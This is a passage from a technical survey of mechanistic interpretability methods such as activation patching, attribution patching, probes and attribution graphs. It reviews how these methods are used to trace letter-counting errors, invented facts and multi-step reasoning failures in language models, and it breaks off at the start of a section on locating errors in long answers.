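The gradient comes from the corrupted run. If a neuron's activation is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and the margin rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect on the margin is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Estimating the effects for the whole network takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

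The formula fails under saturation, as gradient times input does. A common remedy for both is to average the gradient over several points, which in this case lie between the corrupted and clean values. Because these scores are estimates, they are best used to choose which components to test with actual patching.

### Choices that change the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the details of patching affect its results. They repeated earlier experiments on GPT-2 and similar models, varying how they corrupted the prompt, how they measured the effect and how many layers they patched together.

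Researchers can corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When factual questions given to GPT-2 XL were corrupted with noise, the effect of patching feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16, as earlier work had reported. With swapped words, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and hardly stood out.

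Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways unrelated to the missing fact. In the sentences about John and Mary, the name mover heads normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but with noise their attention to the two names was almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the earlier heads that guide the name movers gave a restoration score of 1.04 with swapped words and 0.49 with noise. Noise also made one helpful head look harmful, which would be a serious mistake when searching for the cause of an error. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a physics classifier, noise reversed the sign of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

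They recommend swapping words where possible. The choice of word determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, and translating the sentence into Italian finds those that handle the language. Neither change finds the parts that recognise a request for a location, because the prompt still asks for one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, uses corrupted prompts that swap either the letter of the correct option or its content, because a model could go wrong in handling either.

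**Restoring or damaging.** The three runs above put a clean vector into a corrupted run to see whether it restores the answer. The reverse puts a corrupted vector into a clean run to see whether it breaks the answer. Suppose that the answer depends on two components, A and B:

| | Both A and B needed | Either A or B enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes right |
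| Damage A alone | Answer becomes wrong | Answer stays right |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring a component as a test of whether it is sufficient, and damaging it as a test of whether it is necessary. Restoring therefore misses components that have to work together, and damaging misses those that have a backup.

They illustrate the difference with an invented circuit, a group of connected components that produces a behaviour, which completes "Nobel Peace" with " Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If random words replace both words of the prompt, restoring the neuron alone brings back " Prize", because its saved value already reflects the earlier steps of the clean run. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing.

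In a real error, a late component can therefore get a high restoration score even though the fault occurred earlier.

**Logits or probabilities.** With only two candidate tokens, raising the margin from −6 to −4 increases the correct token's probability by less than 2 percentage points, while raising the margin by the same amount from −1 to 1 adds 46 points. A map based on probabilities therefore exaggerates the importance of any component that acts when the margin is near zero. In Zhang and Nanda's test with swapped words, the last token of the subject looked 4.33 times as important as the middle ones when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as important when they measured the margin.

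Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the John and Mary sentences. The corrupted prompts gave that name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and one of the heads went undetected. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names instead, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected, though measuring the logit margin still revealed both.

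Both guides prefer the margin, but when the model's answer is wrong, a patch can raise the margin just by damaging the network. Damage tends to make the output less decisive, which moves a negative margin towards zero. In the earlier example, a patch that made " Paris" and " Rome" equally likely would score (0 − (−1)) / 4 = 0.25 even if it added no support for " Paris". Checking the two logits separately shows whether the correct one rose or the wrong one just fell. Checking only whether the final answer is right is too coarse for finding components, but it suits a final test of a suspected group.

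Some studies patch a window of neighbouring layers together. In GPT-2 XL, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. The layers may compute something together, or a wide patch may stop corrupted information from entering between them. A strong result for a window is evidence about the window as a whole rather than any single layer, so Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first.

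### How repeatable the results are

Later studies tested whether these methods give consistent results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. A component that matters on one prompt may therefore matter much less on another, even within one simple task.

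Méloux and colleagues then compared pairs of whole circuits, dividing the number of connections both circuits share by the number that appear in either. This overlap averaged 0.56 when the circuits came from different random resamples of the same data, across three tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the settings had larger effects. In one model, one variant's circuit had an overlap of 0.07 with the most typical circuit for the task.

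Seemingly irrelevant details can change the result too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tests a search procedure that removes connections one by one, and finds that testing the heads within a layer in a different order produces substantially different circuits. With attribution patching, changing the names in the John and Mary sentences was enough to change the result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a variant of attribution patching whose results are at least as stable as those of the gradient-averaging method. It also finds that differently worded versions of a task activate different circuits, and recommends analysing them separately.

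But different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the next token should be D. They extracted 75 circuits, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixture. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each also worked on the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

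If this also holds for errors, one analysis produces only one of several lists of heads that would fit equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which gives a more reliable list.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections that the search rejected, and this inflated the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), one circuit scored a perfect 1.00 under patching but 0.35 under zero ablation. Another, found with the simple gradient formula, did worse under zero ablation than the corrupted run, which a score with a minimum of 0 would not have shown.

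Almost all of these tests use tasks that the models usually get right, so it is unclear how repeatable the methods are on real mistakes.

### Finding a prompt that works

Using patching to trace an error requires a second run in which the model answers correctly. The failing prompt serves as the corrupted prompt, and the researcher needs a clean prompt that is nearly identical, has the same answer and doesn't trigger the error. For "The capital of France is", changing France to Germany doesn't help, because a vector from that run would push the model toward " Berlin". "The capital city of France is" might produce " Paris", but the extra word shifts every later token, and the experiment would trace the effect of the word "city".

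Careful matching takes a lot of work even for short prompts. Abdelsalam and colleagues built 45 sets of three Python snippets that differed in one or two places, for example with "odd" instead of "even" in a comment or name. Each change had to keep the token count the same in all four models' tokenisers, and each conflicting pair had to mislead at least one model. A wrong answer from ordinary use seldom comes with a matched prompt, so researchers have developed several workarounds.

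One approach is to corrupt a prompt that the model answers correctly. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* adds typos, spacing errors and similar noise to prompts until some answers become wrong, then patches in vectors from the original prompts and counts how many answers recover. It treats a model's results as confirmed only if a separate check of the patching procedure succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. This method locates errors caused by typos, which may arise in different places from errors on clean text.

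Another method is to patch in a vector from a prompt that states what the model overlooked. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) wrote a version of each prompt that stated an unspoken constraint. It copied the vector at the last token of that version into the run on the original prompt, at the layer where a probe read the constraint best. The patch counted as a success if it shifted the choice towards the right answer by more than 1 nat and shifted the choice on a control prompt without the constraint by no more than 1 nat in either direction. The control matters because a vector from the end of the prompt might contain the answer itself, which would probably shift the choice on both prompts.

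A run with written reasoning can also serve as the successful run. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) runs a model on the same question with and without reasoning, then copies vectors from the reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer run. The two texts don't have to line up, because any position in the reasoning can supply the vector. If the answer becomes right, the vector held enough information and the later layers could use it. The result doesn't identify which component failed when the model answered directly.

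A similar limit applies when the successful and failed cases use different inputs. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models combine a word's tokens into one concept. It copies a component's output from a successful case into a failed one and measures how much of the successful case's concept appears there. A high score shows that the component carries the concept, but the copied output gives the failed case the other word's meaning, so it doesn't correct the original error.

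The most closely matched runs to patch between are two answers to the same prompt. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and kept the 27 prompts that gave at least two correct and two false answers. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and Yangon 17 times. Akarlar then replaced the residual stream at one layer and one step of a false answer with the vector from a correct answer, and also patched in the other direction. Putting a false answer's vector into a correct answer changed the outcome much more often than the reverse. The controls patched in a vector from a correct answer to a different prompt or from another false answer to the same prompt, or drew a fresh sample with no patch.

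Using the same prompt for both runs removes every difference in wording, but it also limits what the experiment can locate. The two runs have identical vectors before the first token, so there is nothing to patch. They separate only because the random draw picked different tokens, and the patch carries over the effects of a luckier draw. As Akarlar acknowledges, the method measures the effects of the split but does not show how it comes about. Finding out why the model gave Yangon a high probability still requires a different prompt or one of the reading methods. The method also cannot help when a model never gets the answer right, and on 20 of the 61 prompts none of the 20 samples was correct.

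## Three errors traced through the network: letter counts, invented facts and multi-step questions

Researchers have traced miscounted letters, invented facts and mistakes in long chains of steps through the network in some detail. In each case, they report that the network contained the right information, or a sign that it lacked the information, but that something else determined the answer. The evidence for this is much stronger in some cases than in others.

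### Do tokens hide the letters?

Language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is that the network never receives the letters. GPT-4's tokeniser splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces each token with a vocabulary number that contains no information about spelling. The network has to learn each token's spelling from its training text, and it has to learn the same word many times over because capitals, spaces and punctuation can change the tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 such variants of "strawberry", which use 22 different tokens in total.

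Boman points out that this does not make counting impossible, because the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

count("strawberry") = count("str") + count("aw") + count("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

The vocabulary is finite, so a network could store the letter counts of every token and add them up across positions. Boman's argument shows only that this is possible, not that trained models do it. It also suggests a way to test whether the tokens or the counting is the problem. Accuracy should depend on how the tokeniser splits a word if the problem is the tokens, and should fall as words get longer and letters repeat more often if it is the counting.

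Uzan and Pinter (2026) compared these factors in *CharBench*, using 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They told seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to reply with only a number. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77 percent of the time. The table shows how strongly four properties correlate with a correct count, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Property | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
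|---|---|---|
| True count | −0.307 | −0.340 |
| Word length | −0.209 | −0.099 |
| Characters per token | −0.136 | −0.083 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.009 |

The true count predicts errors best, and the number of tokens hardly matters, but a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's results. The link with the true count also doesn't show that the models were counting and lost track. Uzan and Pinter found that they tended to answer too low. A model that always answered 1 would be right only when the true count was 1, which would also produce a negative correlation.

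Tokens matter more for questions about position. When GPT-4o had to locate a letter's first or last occurrence, the length of the token containing the letter was the best predictor of an error, with correlations of −0.245 and −0.259.

Rabe and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that models have poor access to spelling, by changing the embeddings. They trained two models with about 0.9 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, and in one of them they mixed each token's spelling into its embedding. That model counted letters with 27.4 percent accuracy, compared with 12.6 percent for the other, a stage sensitivity of 0.148. Poor access to spelling therefore caused some errors in a model of this size. The model with spelling information still got nearly three quarters of the answers wrong, and neither model could spell a single word backwards.

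### Late layers and the right count

If a network does learn its tokens' spelling, a wrong count must come from a later step. Datta and colleagues looked for that step using 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Most of the models they tested were right about a third of the time, no better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B and the Gemma models answered 1 almost every time, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers nearly evenly over the three numbers.

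The probes did much better than the models. At the last token of the word, they recovered the count with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 percent at every layer, so some of the information apparently did not reach that token. Their accuracy there was still well above chance, and they could recover the right count even when the model went on to give a wrong one.

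Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model. After each component, they measured the gap between the probability of the number the model eventually gave and the probability of the right number. These are the average amounts by which late components widened it:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer | 4% | negligible |
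| Attention heads in the last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward part of the last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

They conclude that these components suppress the correct answer in favour of a simple habit, such as always answering 1. The same pattern appeared in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions.

The gap is a poor measure of suppression. If the probability of the wrong number rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while that of the right one stays at 0.2, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4 although nothing has pushed the right number down. Using only wrong answers also guaranteed that the gap would end up positive, and it starts near zero because the logit lens usually gives every digit a tiny probability in early layers. It therefore had to open somewhere, and the output probabilities take shape in the last layers. Prompts whose true answer is 1 would be a useful comparison. If Qwen's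 last layers raise the probability of 1 by the same amount there, they are adding a fixed preference regardless of the right count.

The patching results add little. No attention layer had a strong or consistent effect on the answer, though one late head in Qwen2.5-3B worked against the right count, with restoration scores of about −0.10 to −0.15. Datta and colleagues also patched only pairs in which the model already favoured the right count on the clean prompt. For a model that nearly always answers 1, those are probably mostly prompts whose answer is 1, so the experiment does not cover its typical mistakes.

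### Testing the probes against shortcuts

A probe that detects only a word's length in the network, not a letter count, can still predict the count better than chance, because long words contain more repeated letters. Testing the probe only on new words, as Datta and colleagues did, does not remove this shortcut.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, late November 2026) measured how accurate such shortcuts can be. The researchers tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eleven tasks about letters. For each task, they trained simple predictors without access to the network, using only facts about the word and question, such as the word's length or which letters it contains. They call the best predictor's accuracy the floor, and a probe's accuracy must exceed it to count as evidence about the network.

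In the first version of Acharya and colleagues' counting task, the probes beat the floor in only 2 of the 16 models. The task used equal numbers of words for each count, so words in which the letter occurred three times were usually long. Length alone predicted the answer 43.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for always giving the most common answer. Even with the lengths balanced, the number of repeated letters in the word was a good clue to the answer, and so was the letter in the question, because half of the questions with an answer of 3 were about the letter e.

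They then rebuilt the task so that none of these clues helped. The floor fell to 40.4 percent, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models when the prompt included three solved examples, and in all 16 when it included none. The largest advantage was 25.9 percentage points. This shows a real signal about the count, but about half of it remained when the prompt mentioned the word and the letter without asking anything. A probe at the end of the prompt can therefore be reading spelling information that the network carries whether or not it is asked to count, and the probe may be doing the adding itself.

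Datta and colleagues also used equal numbers of words for each count, so word length could have helped their probes too. They trained a separate probe for each letter, which rules out the letter in the question as a clue. Length alone is unlikely to explain an accuracy above 80 percent, but without a baseline it is unclear how much of that accuracy reflects the network.

Acharya and colleagues also probed words in a sentence with no question, "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence," to separate stored spelling from the effect of a question. The probes could read a word's first, last and most frequent letters above the floor in every model. For the last and most frequent letters, around three quarters of the signal was already in the token embeddings. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the usual explanation, that the network has no access to letters.

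Asking for the last letter added a second signal at the answer position, in the later half of the network, and this signal grew with model size. The answer position held less information about the last letter than the word's own position did in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, but more in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Late layers in larger models therefore make some letter information easier to read. The rebuilt counting task showed no significant growth of this kind, so the finding may not apply to counts.

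### What is left of "known but suppressed"

Models probably store a good deal of spelling, and most of them seem to carry some information about a letter's count to the position where they answer. On the rebuilt counting tasks, probes were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers at every model size, which suggests that the models leave some of this information unused. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds of labelled examples, while the models were given only three.

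This does not show that the network had calculated the count, let alone that later layers suppressed it. Acharya and colleagues changed nothing inside the models and make no causal claims. They mention two other accounts of counting errors from 2026. Sohan Venkatesh reports that a late block of feed-forward layers overwrites a correct count of repeated tokens, depending on the prompt's format. Gabriel Garcia finds the count in a direction nearly perpendicular to the digits' output vectors. The dot product of perpendicular vectors is zero, so the count would have almost no influence on the digits' logits, even if no component suppressed it.

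The two explanations imply different repairs. If a late component overwrites the count, removing that component should raise accuracy. If the output matrix cannot decode the count, removing components won't help, but rotating the count's representation into a direction the matrix can decode should. Datta and colleagues have tested neither repair.

By late 2025, leading models answered the plain strawberry question correctly, and Rabe and colleagues suspect that developers had trained them on it. Small changes to the question still caused mistakes. On 16 November 2025, a misspelling with an extra r and an added parenthesis misled Gemini, and other variants misled ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5. The researchers found these few examples by trying to make the models fail, so the examples don't show how often the models err. Newer models have since replaced all three.

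### Attribution graphs

A model asked about a person who never appeared in its training data can either decline to answer or invent something. Anthropic studied what determines the outcome using attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first developed on an 18-layer model.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The method therefore trains a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "names of famous people".

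For a particular prompt, the method keeps the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at the values from the original model. It also adds a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original. With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones, so the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

effect(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature receives an input of +3 in every conversation. If a "known name" feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of −0.8, it contributes −4, and the total falls to −1. Features cannot have a negative activation, so the "can't answer" feature switches off. These numbers are fictional. Drawing all the large effects as arrows, from the words of the prompt to the next token,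 gives the attribution graph.

The graph describes the imitation model, so researchers have to test its findings by changing the same features in the original model. The graph also can't explain why a head attended to a particular word, because the attention weights are fixed. If an error began with attention to the wrong word, the graph would show the error without its cause.

### Known names and the refusal to answer

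The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of both papers, reports that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features stays active unless features that respond to familiar names inhibit it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the familiar-name features, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers. When the name is an invented one, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

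Anthropic's researchers tested this by asking the model about Batkin while activating the "known answer" features or inhibiting the "can't answer" features. With either change, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. This is good evidence that the features control whether Claude 3.5 Haiku attempts an answer.

To explain ordinary invented facts, Anthropic suggests that a name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model knows little else about the person. For example, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because forcing a model to invent facts does not show that most invented facts arise this way.

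A few months earlier, Ferrando and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) had used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features responded to athletes, films and other subjects the model could recall facts about, and others to subjects it could not. Steering the model with these features made it refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused.

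The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that post-training reused an existing mechanism. They also found that the features disrupt later attention heads that normally carry facts about a subject to the end of the prompt, so misclassifying a familiar subject as unfamiliar could both trigger an unnecessary refusal and keep a stored fact from reaching the answer.

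### A test on smaller models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) gives these ideas mixed support. Kazei put 784 questions to three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals.

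All 147 refusals were on questions about recent events, nearly all of which mention a year. Qwen got about two thirds of the 153 obscure questions wrong but refused none of them. For example, when asked who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, it confidently named the wrong person. This looks more like a default to answer than a default to refuse. The behaviour may still fit Anthropic's account, since the Academy Awards are a familiar subject even if the winner is not. If so, recognising a subject would be a very poor guide to whether the model has the fact.

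Kazei also tested whether a probe could predict a refusal from the vector at the end of the prompt. A probe can succeed by detecting the year in the question, so Kazei compared it with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. The probe separated refusals from wrong answers better than the best of these classifiers, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

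The same problem affects a more striking result in a forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*. A probe identified unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B with 97.4 percent accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24.4 percent of them. This would be a large failure to use available information if the network had represented the questions as unanswerable. To establish that, we would first need to check how well the wording alone identifies them.

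Kazei then pushed Qwen's vectors along a "refusal" direction. Most wrong answers changed to begin like a refusal, usually with the word "As", but only about a third of these became refusals. The rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without changing its vectors, produced refusals at the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, and that opening sometimes leads to a refusal. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact.

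Three methods for finding the refusal direction gave directions 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing along any of them had much the same effect. A successful push is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the direction the model uses. Kazei also found no single feature for invented answers, and suggests that they come from the model's ordinary answering process when it lacks a fact.

### Do recall and uncertainty use the same parts?

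If a separate mechanism detects whether the model has a fact, damaging that mechanism should change the model's confidence without changing its answers. Teplica, Liu and colleagues looked for this separation in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters (*SCIURus*, NAACL 2025). They measured each model's confidence with a probe trained on its last layer to predict what share of 32 sampled answers to a question would be correct.

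For each question, researchers erased the embeddings of the subject, such as "Google Street View", and then restored the original vectors one place at a time. If recall and confidence use the same parts of the network, a restoration that recovers half of the correct token's lost probability should also recover half of the lost confidence.

In most cases, this rule explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the right token's probability between places. Setting whole attention or feed-forward layers to zero gave a weaker match (a median of 33 percent), though still better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

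Some of the overlap is inevitable because the probe reads the last layer, so anything that damages the vectors on which the answer depends can also disturb the probe. The test with restored vectors also left out questions on which the right token had a probability of 5 percent or less, which excludes the most confident errors. Teplica and colleagues noticed that confidence and the answer often reached the last position through attention heads in different layers, which allows for partly separate recognition features like Anthropic's. For error tracing, the overlap means that whatever damages the recall of a fact may also damage the warning that the fact is missing.

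### Attention heads that compete over the next step

In a long calculation or puzzle, the prompt usually contains everything the model needs, but one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. The risk of an error grows with the number of steps, as it does with borderline carries in long addition. If each step independently has a 98 percent chance of being right, the model gets 10 steps in a row right 82 percent of the time, but 50 in a row only 36 percent.

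In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a few kinds of step cause most failures. They tested four models with up to about 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including multiplication, short programming problems and concatenating the last letters of words. Each task can be made longer without requiring a new skill. In one puzzle, the model must track something with two possible states through a list of actions by named people. With 50 actions, 78.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors came from recalling the wrong name. As tasks grew longer, the main kinds of error became much more common, while the rest changed little.

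Because the errors cluster in this way, Li and colleagues could compare right and wrong predictions at the same kind of step. They first looked for the heads that write the answer into the residual stream. Using the logit lens just after a layer's attention step, they measured how much of a token's probability disappears when they subtract one head's output:

score = (P with the head − P without it) / P with the head

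If the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the head scores 0.8. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the high-scoring heads were mostly in layers 20 to 26 of 28. Six of the top ten were the same for right and wrong predictions. When the prediction was wrong, two of these heads still promoted both candidates, with the wrong token at an average rank of 2.5 and the right one at 4.3. The error probably doesn't start in the heads that write the answer, since they mix what earlier layers supply.

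To find the earlier cause, Li and colleagues set the model's 784 heads to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the final probabilities. Removing any of about ten heads, nearly all in the first layer, destroyed both right and wrong predictions. Among the other heads, those that supported right predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported wrong ones.

Removing any one of four heads in the second group raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on errors in the puzzle about named people. Li and colleagues had used the same errors to choose the heads, which tends to exaggerate the effect. But in new samples from this puzzle and from multiplication, removing a head still corrected errors and mostly left correct predictions unchanged. After the correction, the 15 heads that mattered most overlapped 93 percent with those in ordinary correct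 predictions, so the model seems to have returned to its usual way of solving the step.

Li and colleagues call these "erroneous processing heads" and describe two competing lines of reasoning, one of which suppresses the other. That description is doubtful because three of the four heads are in the first layer, where they have access only to token embeddings and not to intermediate results. They may just supply crude information, such as which names appear nearby, that a later component processes incorrectly. If so, removing them would correct the answer without identifying the faulty step.

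### Correcting the steps while the model runs

Li and colleagues also tested whether removing heads helps when nobody has marked the errors in advance. Whenever the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, a small trained model chooses three heads from a list of 8 to 10. The method removes each head separately and takes a majority vote on the next token. In a second version, the researchers gave the method the exact locations of the errors. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks.

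| Model | Unchanged | Heads removed at high entropy | Heads removed at known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

For Qwen2.5, the two versions have stage sensitivities of 0.068 and 0.196. The second version has an unfair advantage because it is told that a token is wrong. To check how much this information helps by itself, Li and colleagues banned the model's first choice and let it choose again. This helped only slightly on the puzzle about named people and substantially lowered accuracy on multiplication and one of the programming tasks. Choosing a head at random also gave smaller improvements than choosing the right one.

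Removing heads has clear limits. LLaMA3 got every multiplication problem wrong in all three columns, so the method cannot supply a skill that the model lacks. Qwen3, the newest and strongest of the four models, gained the least, partly because it was already close to 100 percent on several tasks.

### Where the right information was lost

| Error | Last sign of the right information | Strongest intervention | Effect on wrong answers |
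|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counts | Partly readable at the end of the prompt | Patching a late attention head | Not tested on typical errors |
| Invented facts | Features that respond to unfamiliar names | Switching these and related features on or off | Some become refusals, none gain the missing fact |
| Multi-step questions | Heads in late layers that promote both the right and the wrong token | Removing one earlier head | Some become correct |

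The causal evidence is strongest for multi-step questions. The intervention corrected real mistakes, it worked on two tasks that Li and colleagues had not used to choose the heads, and the final accuracy accounts for any correct answers it turned wrong. Still, the evidence that certain heads contribute to errors is stronger than the evidence that they compute a wrong line of reasoning.

Several groups studying invented facts have altered features or directions inside models from three developers, and could shift the model's behaviour either way. But they were mostly controlling whether the model answers at all. Changing a refusal feature cannot show whether the missing fact was never in the network or was partly there, as the results with First-Token Cueing suggest for some questions.

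Letter counting has the weakest causal evidence of the three errors, although it is the simplest task and the one in which the right information is easiest to define. The experiment with spelling-aware embeddings shows that the input representation matters in small models. The claim about late layers still needs an experiment that alters the suspected components and tests whether this corrects the model's wrong counts without changing its right ones.

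## Finding where a long answer goes wrong

Suppose someone asks a model which river flows through the capital of France, and it writes: "The capital of France is Lyon. The Rhône flows through Lyon. So the answer is the Rhône." The final answer is wrong, but it follows from the two sentences before it, and the second of those is true. Patching or attribution at the final " Rhône" would lead back to the previous sentence, from which the model copied the name correctly. The error starts two sentences before the answer, at " Lyon", so that is the token to explain.

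Every token in an answer becomes input for all the later ones, so a researcher studying a long answer has to find where the text went wrong before looking for the cause in the network. The end of the answer is a poor place to look, because the earlier text largely determines it. A model can assign a probability close to 1 to its final answer even when its probabilities were spread over several options at the start.

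One approach traces the final word back through the network. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to questions such as whether Harry Potter can book a flight, which Gemma2-9B answers with a few sentences of reasoning. The method uses patching to find the five attention heads with the largest direct effect on a token, then repeats the process for the two earlier tokens to which those heads attend most. In the Harry Potter example, the trace goes from "no" to "cannot" to "fictional" to "Harry Potter". Each round relies partly on attention weights, which can be misleading, and follows only a few of many possible paths. Most other studies work with the text itself.

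### What counts as the first error

Here is a longer fictional answer to the same question:

1. The capital of France is Marseille.
2. Wait, Marseille is a port in the south.
3. I'll look for the city with the most famous restaurants.
4. So the capital is Lyon.
5. The Rhône flows through Lyon, so the answer is the Rhône.

Step 1 is the first false statement, but the model later retracts it. Step 4 is the first false statement that the model never recovers from. Replacing step 3 may well change the outcome more than replacing any other step, even though step 3 is a plan and so is neither true nor false.

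Researchers have used all three definitions. *InT* (2026) defines a critical error as a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the reasoning and is not corrected or disputed by any later step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles retractions by removing everything the model has taken back and judging only the derivation that remains.

How an error is defined strongly affects how many are found. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into paragraphs and counted a paragraph as invalid only if it introduced an error that prevented the right final answer. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the paragraphs, with human checks, and 43.5 percent of the reasoning traces contained exactly one invalid paragraph. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted every error and grouped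 those that led to one another into trees. On competition problems, Qwen3-8B's first attempt had an average of 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, or nearly 50 errors in total. The two studies also used different models, but the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap.

Zhu and colleagues also found that more than 85 percent of failures began in the first 30 percent of the trace. This is partly because the models continue for so long after an error. An error at paragraph 20 is halfway through a 40-paragraph trace, but only a fifth of the way through a 100-paragraph one. Wrong traces in the study were much longer than right ones, and most of the extra length came after the error.

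A wrong step can also look correct when it first appears. Automatic checkers usually read a solution in order and reject the first step that doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the error may have occurred earlier and only become visible at the rejected step. They add a second test of whether each step is a sound basis for the next. They prove that with this test, the first warning never comes later than it would have without it, and sometimes comes earlier. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a second test can only add warnings.

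The second test would not catch "The capital of France is Lyon", because the sentence about the Rhône follows from it. The method therefore treats a warning as only a starting point. A language model then proposes likely origins of the error from the whole trace, and the method compares them using rewritten steps.

### Resampling at every token

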